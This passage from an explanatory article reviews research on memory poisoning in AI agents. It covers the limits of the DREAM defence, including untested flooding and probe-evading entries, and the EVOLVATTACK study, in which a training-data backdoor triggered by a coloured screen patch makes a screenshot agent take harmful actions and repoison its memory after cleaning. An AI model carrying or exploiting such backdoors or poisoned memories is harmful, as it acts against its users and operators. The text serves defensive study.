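DREAM could make a healthy store less useful. If *R* follows a bell curve, about 21% of entries fall below the threshold even when none is planted. An entry regains weight only if it passes the probe and has a usefulness score above 0.5, which it earns by being retrieved for tasks that succeed. Under the published rule, all other entries lose weight. With the health-records settings, an unsuspicious entry with a usefulness score of zero would keep only 2% of its weight after the ten passes of one repair. Searches would then rarely return it, so it would have little chance to recover.

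In the paper's plots, genuine entries keep almost all their weight, so DREAM evidently didn't suppress most of them in that test. But the accuracy comparisons all use attacked stores, so they don't show how many useful entries DREAM would suppress in a clean one.

Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of entries are malicious. They planted four in their main tests and up to 64 in another. In a large flood, the average that DREAM uses for comparison would mostly reflect planted entries. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the probe could try to write entries that pass it, but they consider this unlikely given the access that current attacks assume. They have not tested DREAM against an attack meant only to make the memory useless.

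### When the contamination comes back

A memory store can fill with bad entries again after a successful cleaning. *EVOLVATTACK* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots. The attacker poisons part of the model's training data, so the model learns to take a harmful action when a small coloured patch appears on the screen and the agent's memory contains earlier examples of that action. The model occasionally takes the action without such examples. The agent then saves the result, which makes the action more likely next time.

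In one test, the researchers removed every harmful entry at round 13. Later screenshots containing the patch made the agent write new ones, and the attack's success rate eventually reached 100%. Continually adding clean entries helped more, but the rate still reached about 50%.

The model was backdoored, and cleaning the store could not remove that cause. So the experiment doesn't show that one cleaning would fail with an uncompromised model. Such a model could still contaminate its memory again if it reread the web page that planted the first entry, or if it found a surviving summary and saved the false claim as a new entry. The operator should block the original source before allowing writes again, and keep asking the test questions afterwards. If accuracy falls again with the source blocked and no copies left, the operator should check the model next.
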